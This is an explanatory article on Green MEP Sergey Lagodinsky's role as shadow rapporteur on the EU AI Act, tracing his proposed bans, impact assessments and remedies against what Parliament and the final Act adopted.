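# Sergey Lagodinsky's work on the EU AI Act as Greens/EFA shadow rapporteur

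## The assignment and what a shadow rapporteur does

Sergey Lagodinsky is a German lawyer and Green politician who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2019. He was born in Astrakhan and came to Germany with his family in 1993. He studied law in Göttingen and public administration at Harvard, and later worked for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens. He and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, negotiated the EU's AI Act for Parliament's Greens/European Free Alliance group (Greens/EFA).

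The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Madiega (2021) explains in *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing for Parliament's research service, that it sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It allows a much longer list of high-risk uses, including many in hiring, education and policing, but attaches duties to them. For example, the provider (whoever develops the system and puts it on the market) must manage its risks and make human oversight possible. A third group of systems has only transparency duties, so that people know, for example, that they are talking to a chatbot. The Act places no further obligations on other systems. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, with stricter ones for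 the most capable.

Much of the political debate was over which uses of AI to ban and which to classify as high-risk. A high-risk use is allowed, but companies must bear the cost of complying with the rules. Moving it to the banned list prohibits it, while taking it off the high-risk list removes most of the duties.

### The job, step by step

When a committee of the European Parliament takes up a bill, one member, the rapporteur, leads the work and drafts the committee's report. Parliament's rules let each political group name a shadow rapporteur, who follows the bill and looks for compromises on the group's behalf.

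The shadow's first task is to table amendments. On the AI Act, the rapporteurs published their draft in April 2022, and by the summer members had submitted over 3,000 amendments, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022). When two rapporteurs come from different groups, their draft can leave a lot out. Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act* reports that in the 2026 revision, the two rapporteurs' draft covered only the points they had been able to agree on, and the shadows' amendments were expected to add the rest.

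The bargaining that follows takes far longer. A committee cannot sensibly vote on thousands of rival amendments one by one, so the rapporteurs write compromise amendments, each meant to replace a cluster of them. The shadows say what their groups need in return for support. Staff go through the wording in technical meetings, and the members meet to discuss the political questions. According to Table.Media's *New roadmap for the AI Act in parliament* (2023), the negotiators had worked through the entire text by March 2023, but the rapporteurs still planned two more technical and three political meetings. The groups reached a common position on 27 April, after what Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation* calls several months of internal negotiations.

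Once Parliament has a position, it negotiates with the Commission and the Council, which represents the member state governments, in closed talks called trilogues. The rapporteurs lead Parliament's team, which includes the shadows of any group that wants to take part. The shadow also advises the group on how to vote in committee and in plenary. Most members have not read the several hundred pages of draft law and rely heavily on that advice, though they don't have to follow it.

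A shadow rapporteur sees drafts early, can propose exact wording, and speaks for a group whose votes the rapporteurs would like to have. The rapporteurs on the AI Act wanted those votes. Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support*, published around the committee vote of May 2023, describes late adjustments to the text and the hope of a strong majority in plenary. A wide majority helps Parliament in the trilogues because the Council then finds it harder to argue that Parliament would settle for less.

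The rapporteurs control the drafting, and a shadow rapporteur cannot veto a compromise that enough other groups accept. Greens/EFA held roughly a tenth of the seats at the time, so its demands needed support from other groups. Parliament then had to agree the text with the governments in the Council, which decides on an equal footing, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) notes.

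### Which seats Lagodinsky held

Parliament gave the bill jointly to its internal market and consumer protection committee (IMCO) and its civil liberties committee (LIBE), which also covers justice and policing. Under this procedure, both committees work on a single report and vote on it together. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, was rapporteur for IMCO, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, was rapporteur for LIBE. Madiega also lists twelve shadow rapporteurs, including both Greens, but does not say which Green covered which committee.

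The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2022) of a joint meeting on 26 October 2022 record Van Sparrentak speaking for IMCO and Lagodinsky for LIBE in a discussion of compromise amendments. The attendance list shows Lagodinsky as a substitute member of LIBE. This seems to have mattered little, since Tudorache, the committee's rapporteur, is also listed as a substitute.

An earlier meeting is more puzzling. On 30 June 2022, according to the Danish minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokol* (2022), Lagodinsky spoke for both LIBE and IMCO, and then a second time for the Committee on Culture and Education (CULT). The minutes give no reason. The likeliest one is that he was standing in for absent colleagues:

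- Van Sparrentak is missing from the attendance list. So is Marcel Kolaja, the Czech member of the Greens/EFA group who had written CULT's opinion on the bill.
- The only other member recorded as speaking for both lead committees is Cornelia Ernst of The Left, and her group's second shadow, Kateřina Konečná, is missing from the list as well.
- In October, with Van Sparrentak present, each of the two Greens spoke for one committee.

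The second speech also fits that day's format. Table.Media reported the next morning that the lead committees had asked members from other committees to state their priorities. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, also spoke twice, once for LIBE and once for the Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI), whose opinion he was writing.

Lagodinsky himself most probably shadowed Voss's opinion for the Greens, though the evidence is indirect. Parltrack's *16 Shadow opinions of Sergey Lagodinsky*, a list on a website that collects Parliament's data, includes one opinion on the AI Act but doesn't name the committee. The June minutes name five committees that gave opinions, and JURI is the only one in which Lagodinsky held a seat at the time. He was its vice-chair from July 2019 to July 2024, according to Parltrack's *Sergey Lagodinsky*. CULT is the other candidate, because he signed amendments there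 too, but a member of the Greens was writing that committee's opinion, so the group had little need of a shadow.

The JURI seat would have brought influence over the bill. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Axel Voss expects intense discussions in European Parliament* describes JURI as an associated committee with certain exclusive powers over the bill. Parliament's rules require the lead committees to accept an associated committee's amendments without a vote on matters within those powers. JURI approved Voss's opinion in September 2022 by 17 votes to one.

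Before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Lagodinsky had been the Greens' shadow rapporteur in JURI on three of Parliament's own reports about AI, covering ethics, civil liability and international law. He was also a substitute on Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence. He returned to the Act in 2026 as JURI's rapporteur for an opinion on the law amending it. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Sergey Lagodinsky* introduces him as "AI Act Co-Rep" for his group, which refers to the work he shared with Van Sparrentak, but he was never one of the Act's two rapporteurs.

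### From proposal to law

Most of the formal dates below come from EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD COM (2021) 206*, the EU's official file on the bill. It dates the proposal to 22 April 2021, a day later than Parliament does, and the table uses Parliament's date. The amendment dates come from Parltrack's *Activities of Sergey Lagodinsky related to 2021/0106(COD)*, and the date of the political agreement comes from *EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023), a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn.

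| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 24 March 2022 | Lagodinsky's amendments in JURI |
| 1 April 2022 | His amendments in CULT |
| 20 April 2022 | Benifei and Tudorache's draft report |
| 13 June 2022 | Lagodinsky's amendments in the joint IMCO-LIBE procedure |
| 27 April 2023 | The political groups agree on a common position |
| 11 May 2023 | IMCO and LIBE adopt the report: 84 for, 7 against, 12 abstentions |
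| 14 June 2023 | Plenary adopts Parliament's negotiating position: 499 for, 28 against, 93 abstentions |
| June to December 2023 | Trilogues |
| 8–9 December 2023 | Political agreement, reached overnight |
| 13 March 2024 | Plenary adopts the negotiated text: 523 for, 46 against, 49 abstentions |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it |
| 12 July 2024 | Publication in the Official Journal; the Act enters into force in August |

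In the June 2023 plenary vote, members decided Parliament's negotiating position, and in March 2024 they voted on the deal its negotiators had reached. Both majorities were so large that the some 70 Greens/EFA members could not have defeated the bill by voting the other way. This limits how much leverage one can attribute to Lagodinsky, who could have threatened to narrow the rapporteurs' majority but not to block the law. Green votes could matter much more on individual provisions, where the other groups were split.

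### What each kind of source can show

Amendments are the best evidence of what Lagodinsky wanted, since they carry his name, a date and exact wording. Parltrack lists 601 of them on the AI Act, more than a fifth of all the amendments it has for him. That number overstates how many separate proposals he made, because he tabled a good part of the same material twice, first in JURI and then in the joint procedure. For instance, a proposed new recital (one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law) on the term "automated decision-making" appears in both places in nearly the same words. Colleagues often sign such amendments together, so he is not necessarily the only author of a text that carries his name. Negotiators also routinely use amendments to ask for more than they expect to get.

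Lagodinsky's amendments all date from the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. In April 2023, according to Agence Europe, new AI systems were prompting the rapporteurs to look again at general-purpose AI. The amendments therefore can't show what he argued on that subject in the last year of the talks.

An amendment's wording can appear in a later text without the amendment having influenced it. In March 2022 Lagodinsky proposed adding the environment to the public interests listed in recital 13, and adding a sentence to recital 16 inviting member states to introduce further flexibilities for research. Both ideas appear in the opinion JURI adopted that September, Voss (2022), *Stellungnahme des Rechtsausschusses*, the second almost word for word. JURI may have taken them from Lagodinsky, but another member may have tabled the same words, or Lagodinsky may have borrowed them from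 an earlier draft by Voss. Comparing the two documents is not enough to determine which happened.

The June 2022 meeting lasted 59 minutes, and its minutes record who attended, in what capacity, and who spoke, but not what they said. Press releases and interviews do record arguments, and a dated statement is good evidence of the position a politician was willing to defend that day. Such statements are poor evidence of who achieved what, because every group in the negotiations had reason to claim credit for the popular parts of the deal and blame someone else for the rest.

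The trilogues are the hardest part to observe from outside. Negotiators work from a table that sets the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's versions side by side, with a column for the compromise, and the institutions seldom publish it while they are bargaining. Parliament's progress note from that autumn, European Parliament (2023), says about the talks only that meetings had taken place in June, July, September and October and that they were continuing.

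The remaining option is to compare the texts from before and after the closed negotiations. If a demand appears in Lagodinsky's amendments and in Parliament's position of June 2023 but not in the final Act, it won enough support in Parliament but was dropped in the talks with the governments. If it is already missing from the June position, it failed inside Parliament. If it appears in all three texts, it survived, but the comparison cannot show who kept it in.

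## The bans he proposed and the bans that became law

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the banned practices. In 2021, the Commission proposed banning four: manipulating people with subliminal techniques, exploiting vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The Act adopted in 2024 bans eight. Lagodinsky wanted far more bans, most of them without exceptions.

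### Reading the 601 amendments

Agence Europe reported that IMCO and LIBE debated some 3,000 amendments in June 2022. The 601 amendments in Parltrack's list are not a fifth of that total, because some of them come from CULT and JURI rather than the joint IMCO-LIBE procedure.

Each amendment changes one place in a text, so a single demand can require many amendments. To remove the police exceptions for live facial recognition, Lagodinsky used at least 14 amendments in IMCO-LIBE alone, eight to Article 5 and six to the recitals. Other amendments only replace one term with another, such as "user" with "deployer". The committees number their amendments separately, so his amendment 571 in JURI is about when a product counts as high-risk, while his amendment 571 in IMCO-LIBE would have banned credit scoring.

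Parltrack runs deleted and inserted words together without marking which are which. Parliament's own files show the Commission's text on the left and the amended text on the right. European Parliament's *Amendments 310* (2022), the JURI file from March, lists Lagodinsky as the only signatory of amendments 311 and 315, and their wording matches Parltrack's. But Parltrack doesn't show co-signatories, so it is safer to read the IMCO-LIBE amendments as a Green position that he signed.

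The run-together text is sometimes ambiguous. For example, in JURI amendment 534, on live facial recognition, it is unclear whether Lagodinsky kept the words "for the purpose of law enforcement". Without them, the ban would have applied to shops and football stadiums, not only to the police. He probably kept them, because his matching recital (JURI 349) is about law enforcement.

### How the list grew between March and June 2022

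Lagodinsky's JURI amendments of March 2022 would have removed every police exception to the ban on live facial recognition. They added a ban on emotion recognition (software that infers feelings or intentions from data such as a face or voice), except when people use it for themselves. They also widened the Commission's other three bans. For example, the ban on manipulation would have covered techniques that weren't subliminal, and economic harm as well as physical and psychological harm. A week later, in CULT, he proposed banning AI for intrusive monitoring to catch rule-breaking, and gave software that watches students during exams as an example.

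In June, he proposed fifteen new points for Article 5 in his IMCO-LIBE amendments. Some covered technologies missing from the March list, such as polygraphs and databases of scraped faces. Others were not limited to particular technologies. Amendment 1345 would have stopped the EU from funding research into AI likely to be used for indiscriminate surveillance, and amendment 1344 would have banned systems built on illegally collected data. Neither proposal is in the Act.

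The most sweeping amendment, IMCO-LIBE 1155, would have banned any AI practice that harms, or is likely to harm, the essence of a fundamental right. In EU law, the essence is the core of a right that no restriction may touch. The ban could have covered abuses that nobody had thought of in 2022. However, a company or police force would have had to work out where the core of each right begins, and would have risked the Act's highest fines if it got this wrong. Lagodinsky also wanted the Commission to be able to add bans on its own, after consulting civil society every year (1346). Under the Act, the Commission must review the list of bans every year, but only Parliament and the Council can change it.

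He hardened his position on two subjects between March and June. In March, his version of recital 38 (JURI 383) still listed predictive policing among the high-risk uses, but in June he proposed to ban it. His March definition of "real-time" identification (JURI 489) covered identification on a continuous or large scale "without limitation to a particular past incident". That seems to leave police free to search recorded footage of one particular crime, which the June text does not.

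### What became of each ban

The table follows the main IMCO-LIBE amendments through the three texts.

| Practice he wanted to ban (IMCO-LIBE amendment) | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | AI Act, 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything harming the essence of a fundamental right (1155) | No ban | No ban | No ban | Dropped |
| Live remote biometric identification in public (1242–1279) | Ban for police, with three exceptions | Ban for everyone, no exceptions | Ban for police, with three revised exceptions | Narrowed |
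| The same from recorded footage (1242) | High-risk | Ban, with one exception for police | High-risk, with extra rules for police | High-risk |
| Biometric categorisation (1289) | Duty to inform people | Ban for sensitive characteristics | Ban on inferring certain sensitive traits | Narrowed |
| Emotion recognition (1295) | Duty to inform people; high-risk for police and border authorities | Ban in policing, border management, work and education | Ban in work and education, except for medical or safety reasons | Narrowed |
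| Constant monitoring at work or school (1306) | High-risk at work | High-risk at work and in exams | High-risk at work and in exams | High-risk |
| Recommender systems that systematically suggest disinformation (1315) | No rule | High-risk on the largest social media platforms | No specific rule | Dropped |
| Predictive policing (1318) | High-risk | Ban if based on profiling, personality or past crimes | Ban if based solely on profiling or personality | Narrowed |
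| Risk profiling of migrants (1323) | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| Polygraphs for police and border authorities (1329) | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| Scraped face databases (1336) | No ban | Ban | Ban | Adopted almost in full |
| Credit scoring (recital, 571) | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| AI decisions on welfare benefits (recital, 571) | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |

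Only the ban on scraped databases became law more or less as Lagodinsky had proposed it. The Act forbids AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet or security cameras. His amendment also covered other biometric data, such as voices.

Several demands for bans failed in Parliament before the governments in the Council had any say. Parliament left risk profiling of migrants, polygraphs, credit scoring, welfare decisions and workplace monitoring on the high-risk list rather than banning them. After the plenary vote in June 2023, Amnesty International UK expressed concern that refugees and migrants had been left out. A ban on credit scoring was always unlikely because banks score loan applicants everywhere in the EU. It would have affected ordinary lending, whereas most of the other bans target surveillance.

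The other losses came in the trilogues. The committees had voted to ban emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and educational institutions, as Computer Weekly reported. The Act keeps the ban only for workplaces and educational institutions. A call centre may not use AI to infer its employees' moods from their voices, but police may use similar software on a suspect if the system meets the high-risk requirements and other laws allow it.

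Lagodinsky's amendment would have banned all biometric categorisation systems, even those that sort people by age. Parliament limited the ban to sensitive characteristics. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) lists gender and citizenship status as examples, but neither is in the final list, which covers race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. The Act also exempts the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. *Recital 30* gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour, which police can use.

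The Act bans predictive policing software that assesses whether someone will commit a crime based "solely" on a profile or personality traits. Software that also considers other evidence is legal but classed as high-risk. Lagodinsky's amendment had no such condition and also covered predictions about groups and places, so it would have banned systems that forecast which streets will have burglaries next week. The final ban does not cover those systems.

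### Facial recognition from the proposal to the law

The legal term is remote biometric identification: identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces, or other bodily features, with a database. The Commission proposed to ban it only where police use it live and in publicly accessible places, and it made exceptions for three purposes:

- searching for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children
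- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a terrorist attack
- finding or prosecuting suspects in any of 32 kinds of crime, if the maximum sentence is at least three years

Police would have needed prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, except in urgent cases. Each member state could decide whether to allow these uses. There was no ban for recorded footage or for private companies.

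Lagodinsky deleted all three exceptions and the paragraphs on authorisation that depended on them. His June amendments also extended the ban to recorded footage, online spaces and the development and sale of the systems. He argued in his recital 18 (IMCO-LIBE 449) that cameras and storage had improved so much that searching old recordings would amount to a "surveillance time machine" that would let the authorities reconstruct where people had been and whom they had met.

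Governments wanted police to be able to use the technology in rare and grave cases, such as a child abduction or a warning of an attack. The Council's negotiating position of December 2022 kept such exceptions. The Commission had argued in recital 19 of its proposal that the public interest outweighs the risks in these narrowly defined situations. On this view, a total ban would stop police from using the technology in the very cases where most people would want them to, and authorisation by a judge deals with the danger of abuse.

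In his recitals, Lagodinsky replied that the technology leaves people with a justified feeling of constant surveillance, gives whoever runs it uncontrollable power, and discourages people from joining demonstrations. He also pointed to discriminatory errors, which he traced to design decisions and training data as well as to technical inaccuracy (IMCO-LIBE 551). His group, Greens/EFA, similarly wrote in *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* that facial recognition "wrongfully report[s] large numbers of innocent citizens".

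Even a low rate of false matches can produce many false alerts. If cameras in a station compared 100,000 passers-by a day with a list of wanted people, and the software wrongly matched one face in a thousand, police would get about 100 false alerts a day. This would happen even if nobody on the list ever came through the station.

The argument from errors gets weaker as the software becomes more accurate, but the argument from surveillance doesn't. To find one abducted child, the system has to scan everyone who walks past, and the cameras and software have to be in place beforehand. A judge can limit when police switch the system on, but the capacity to track everyone is still there. Lagodinsky's recitals don't directly address the case of an abducted child. They imply that the harm to everyone else is too great even then, but someone who thinks that safeguards usually work has little reason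 to agree.

Parliament sided with Lagodinsky on live biometric identification. Its June 2023 position banned the practice in public places for police and private users, with no exceptions, which Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* describes as a full ban. Parliament did not go as far as he had demanded on identification from recorded footage. Pingen notes that it allowed law enforcement to use this to prosecute serious crimes once a judge had authorised it.

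In the trilogues, negotiators restored the exceptions for live identification in a different form. The first now covers missing persons and victims of abduction, human trafficking and sexual exploitation. This is narrower than the Commission's "potential victims of crime", but a missing person need not be a child or a crime victim. The exception for suspects shrank from 32 kinds of crime to 16, including terrorism, murder and rape, and the crime must now carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The exception for terrorism became looser, since a "genuine and foreseeable" threat of an attack is enough.

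The safeguards are much stricter than in the proposal. Police may use live identification only to confirm the identity of the specific person they are looking for. They must first assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In urgent cases they can register it later and start without authorisation, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. They may not make a decision that harms someone legally based only on the system's output. Member states must pass a law before their police can use any of the exceptions, and they can set stricter limits or allow none of them.

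The rules are weaker for recorded footage. The Act classifies systems that identify people in it as high-risk, and police using them to look for a suspect or a convicted person must request authorisation within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts linked to the crime. Parliament had wanted to limit these searches to serious crimes, but the Act doesn't. It does forbid police to use the systems in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. This rules out the worst version of Lagodinsky's time machine, but police can still search recordings in ordinary investigations.

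### Who else had proposed the bans

The rapporteurs' draft report of April 2022 (European Parliament, 2022) added only one ban to the Commission's list, on predictive policing. Benifei and Tudorache argued that the practice violates human dignity and the presumption of innocence. Lagodinsky's March amendments had left it among the high-risk uses, so the ban can't be credited to him, but he may have helped to widen it. Parliament's position of June 2023 extended the ban to administrative offences and to predictions that draw on a person's location. Both changes brought it closer to his amendment, which covered "other offences" and places.

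Lagodinsky was early to support a ban on live facial recognition, but so were many others. The draft report left the subject out, presumably because the two rapporteurs had not yet agreed on it. According to EDRi's *The European Parliament must go further to empower people*, a commentary by a network of digital rights groups, many shadow rapporteurs already supported a full ban, and Benifei had publicly called for one. Tudorache came to support a ban too, at least on paper. Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)* includes amendments from June 2022 that would ban live identification by police in public and delete the recitals setting out the exceptions. With both rapporteurs in favour, Parliament would probably have adopted this ban without Lagodinsky. However, Tudorache's version of recital 18 concerns only live systems, so the pressure to restrict identification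 from recorded footage as well must have come from elsewhere, and the Greens are an obvious candidate.

Many of the ideas came from outside Parliament. In June 2021, the EU's data protection authorities called for bans on recognising people in public places, on sorting them by traits such as ethnicity and, with some exceptions, on inferring their emotions. Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report* (2022) refers to a joint statement on the Act that 123 organisations had signed by November 2021. In May 2022, campaigners also supplied wording in Access Now's *Joint civil society amendments to the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which proposed banning biometric categorisation at a distance in public places, and discriminatory categorisation anywhere. Lagodinsky's March list has no ban on categorisation, but his June list has one that goes further than the campaigners'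 proposal. He could have got the idea from them, though the dates alone don't prove it.

The Act bans manipulation that works by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision, causing them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Lagodinsky proposed almost exactly this in March 2022 (JURI 507), and the Commission's text had nothing like it. But the phrase comes from the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, where any lawyer working on manipulation would have found it.

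In March 2022 Lagodinsky proposed the term "biometrics-based data" (JURI 484) for bodily signals that may not identify anyone, such as a pulse or a way of typing. Without it, a company could have argued that reading emotions from a heartbeat involves no biometric data and so falls outside the rules. Less than four weeks later, the rapporteurs' draft report contained the same term, with a nearly identical definition and the same examples in the same order. This is the best evidence that the rapporteurs took something from Lagodinsky, though both may have copied an earlier text. The term is not in the Act, but the Act closes the same gap by defining biometric data without requiring that they identify a person.

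## Accountability: the duties and remedies he proposed and what was adopted

Several uses of AI that Lagodinsky wanted to ban, such as credit scoring and polygraphs at the border, ended up on the high-risk list instead. How well the Act protects people in those cases depends on the duties attached to high-risk systems. The Commission's 2021 proposal put most of these duties on the provider and few on the deployer, the person or body that uses the system. It gave people who lose a job or a loan because of an AI system no right to an explanation and no way to complain. Lagodinsky's amendments, as Parltrack lists them, would have put more duties on deployers and given people a right to an explanation and a way to complain.

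### The fundamental rights impact assessment

His main new duty for deployers was to assess in writing, before using a high-risk system, how it might affect people's rights. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position contained such a duty. The version he tabled in March 2022 (JURI 717, with 712) works like this:

1. The deployer identifies the groups of people the system is likely to affect.
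2. It describes the system's purpose, where and for how long it will run, whether its use is legal, and its likely effects on fundamental rights, marginalised groups and the environment.
3. It lists measures to reduce the harm and estimates how well they will work. If it can't find adequate measures, it may not use the system.
4. It sends the assessment to the authorities and to "relevant stakeholders", who have six weeks to respond. If one group faces a particular risk, it must also notify organisations that represent that group.
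5. It takes the responses into account and decides whether to go ahead.
6. If it does, it publishes the results in a public EU database.

The deployer would have to repeat this for each new deployment. However, it would judge for itself whether its measures were adequate, and the authorities could comment on the plan during the six weeks but not veto it. Publication would probably have been the stronger check, since journalists and campaigners could have compared what a deployer promised with what it did.

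The June version (IMCO-LIBE 1671) extends the duty to providers, and the matching recital (667) refers to "both producers and deployers". This makes sense because the provider knows how the system works and the deployer knows whom it will affect. The June version also requires the assessments to be repeated regularly, and the recital lets the supervisory authority review them. But the June version replaces the six-week period with a general duty to consult affected groups, civil society, trade unions and employers' organisations.

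Parliament's position of June 2023 would have required deployers to carry out an assessment for almost all the listed high-risk uses. It kept the rule against using a system without a plan to reduce the harm and gave outside bodies six weeks to respond. Such a specific time limit makes a link to JURI 717 more likely, although another member could have tabled the same text.

The trilogues removed much of this, mainly by narrowing who must do the assessment. *Article 27*, as adopted in 2024 and published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers only public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance, so most private employers have no such duty. It also leaves out systems used in critical infrastructure, as Parliament's version had.

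The adopted assessment also requires less than Lagodinsky proposed. Deployers must still describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm and how people will oversee it. But the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked 6 fundamental rights impact assessment* that they must identify measures to take if "these risks materialise", whereas Lagodinsky wanted measures that reduce the harm beforehand. The Act doesn't forbid using a system whose risks the deployer can't reduce, and it doesn't require consultation or an estimate of energy use.

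Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the assessment results by submitting a filled-out template. Public authorities must also put a summary in the EU database, but a bank doesn't have to publish anything. The Act sets no maximum fine for breaching Article 27, so the penalty for skipping an assessment depends on national law. A journal article, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, argues that Article 27 is only a minimum and that member state authorities may scrutinise systems more rigorously before using them.

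### Information, refusal and explanation

Lagodinsky also proposed rights for "AI subjects", meaning people affected by an AI system. Under IMCO-LIBE 1146, providers and deployers would have had to tell people when a system evaluates them, makes predictions about them, recommends things to them or influences their access to services. This would have applied to all AI systems, including a shop's product recommendations. Under the Act's narrower duty, deployers must tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Separate rules cover chatbots, deepfakes and a few other cases.

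The same amendment ends with a right "not to be subject to a high-risk AI system", with no exceptions. Read literally, it would let a suspect refuse police software and a driver refuse the AI that helps control traffic lights. Lagodinsky almost certainly didn't intend this, but the amendment doesn't specify what a deployer must offer instead or when it may refuse such a request. Neither Parliament's position nor the Act contains this right.

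His right to object (1150) was more limited. It covered decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an AI system takes alone or that rely on its output "to a significant degree". The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when they are fully automated. Lagodinsky would have added the common case where an official or manager formally decides but mostly follows the software. The amendment doesn't specify what must happen after someone objects, and the Act has no equivalent right.

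The right to an explanation survived, in a weaker form. Under IMCO-LIBE 1152, every significant decision made with the help of AI would have come with an explanation, without the person having to ask. It had to cover:

- how far the system's output influenced the decision
- the main factors and their relative weight
- the person's own data, including anything the system had inferred about them
- the category in which the system had placed them
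- whether people in similar circumstances got the same decision and, if not, why

The last item would be especially useful to someone who suspects discrimination, but it would be hard to provide. The deployer would have to decide which cases count as similar and describe them without revealing personal data.

The Act's version, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the listed high-risk systems rather than all AI. It applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Parliament's 2023 text had also required deployers to explain the main parameters and the input data, but neither requirement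 is in the final article.

The Act is less clear about how much the AI must have contributed to a decision. Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the system's output, but the recital explaining it refers to decisions based "mainly" on that output (DATUREX, *Recital 171*, 2024). Recitals can't override an article, but they guide its interpretation, so a deployer could use this one to argue that it owes no explanation when the software's score was only one of several factors. Lagodinsky's text would have left little room for that argument, because it covered any decision made "with the assistance of" an AI system.

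### Complaints, courts and compensation

Four of his JURI amendments from March 2022 set out what people could do about a breach. They could complain to an authority, which would have to give a first reply within three months and a decision within six (858). If the authority missed these deadlines, they could take it to court (860). They could seek compensation from providers and deployers for financial and other harm (861). Non-profit organisations could exercise these rights for them, or act without a mandate (862).

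These amendments had a large gap. Most of the rights belonged to "end-users" and "consumers", and JURI 474 defines an end-user as someone who uses the system under the deployer's authority, which covers a recruiter using a hiring system but not the job applicant. In June, Lagodinsky proposed extending the right to complain to anyone affected by a system (IMCO-LIBE 2771) and the right to compensation to anyone harmed by a breach (2782). He also proposed a right to ask an authority or court to stop the use of an unlawful system.

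The Act's section on remedies has three articles, covering complaints, explanations and the reporting of infringements, according to the table of contents in Lexaris' *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, according to the unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). This is broader in one respect than either of Lagodinsky's versions, which limited complaints to non-profit organisations and people affected in some way. Under the Act, for example, a journalist whom the system doesn't affect can also complain.

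The Act's right to complain is much weaker once a complaint has been filed. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the Act sets no deadline and gives the complainant no right to a decision. Parliament's 2023 position would have let people go to court if an authority failed to handle a complaint or to report on it within three months, but negotiators also removed this in the trilogues.

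The Act doesn't create a right to compensation either. The Commission proposed separate rules on liability for AI in September 2022 but later withdrew them. People can still sue under other laws, such as the GDPR or national rules on discrimination. Collective action survived in part, because the Act amends the EU's directive on representative actions to let approved bodies sue over breaches that harm consumers. Job applicants, pupils and asylum seekers are usually not consumers in this sense.

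### Outside control

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a step called conformity assessment. The Commission's proposal let providers of most of the listed high-risk systems do this themselves. Lagodinsky wanted an independent body to do it every time (IMCO-LIBE 679 and 2160). He argued in recital amendment 690 that outside checks are a precaution and help maintain trust in AI products, and that losing that trust would also hurt innovation. To keep the assessors independent, he proposed barring them from working for the provider in the 12 months before or after an assessment (2103).

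This failed in Parliament, which kept self-assessment for most listed uses, as does the Act. The main exception is biometrics, where an outside body must do the assessment unless the provider has applied the official technical standards. Products such as medical devices go through whatever outside checks their own laws require.

Lagodinsky got about half of what he asked for on registration. He wanted deployers as well as providers to register high-risk systems in a public database (705), and public authorities to register all their AI systems, high-risk or not (2257). Under Article 49, providers register most of the listed high-risk systems and public authorities register their use of them, but private deployers don't have to register. Entries on policing, migration and border control, which include some of the uses that worried him most, go into a section that the public can't see.

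He also wanted an independent EU board, rather than national authorities, to supervise very large companies (740). A national authority can struggle to police a multinational, especially one that matters to the local economy. The size thresholds come from EU merger law and include a worldwide turnover of more than €2.5 billion. But the operative amendment (2478) is muddled. A company would have had to meet only one of four criteria, and one of them is an EU turnover of more than €100 million, which would have brought in many medium-sized firms.

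The Act's board mainly advises and coordinates. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission supervises general-purpose AI models from companies of any size.

A smaller proposal about supervision made it into the Act. IMCO-LIBE 2995 required the Commission to assess the law's enforcement after some years and, where appropriate, to propose changes to "the structure of enforcement and the need for an EU agency". Article 112 has almost the same sentence, with a deadline of August 2031. Lagodinsky probably adapted the wording from a similar review clause in the Commission's 2020 proposal for the Digital Services Act, and others could have done the same.

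For most breaches, the Commission proposed a maximum fine of 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Lagodinsky wanted to raise it to 6% (2851), but the Act lowered it to 3%. For giving authorities false information, he wanted to raise the maximum from 2% to 4% (2857), but the Act lowered it to 1%.

The environmental duties he proposed were among his most detailed. Amendments 411 (a recital) and 1746 (a new article) would have required developers of high-risk systems to use state-of-the-art methods to save energy and resources, and to build in tools that measure consumption. Amendments 777 and 2980 would have required the Commission to review the environmental impact of AI every two years and consider new legislation.

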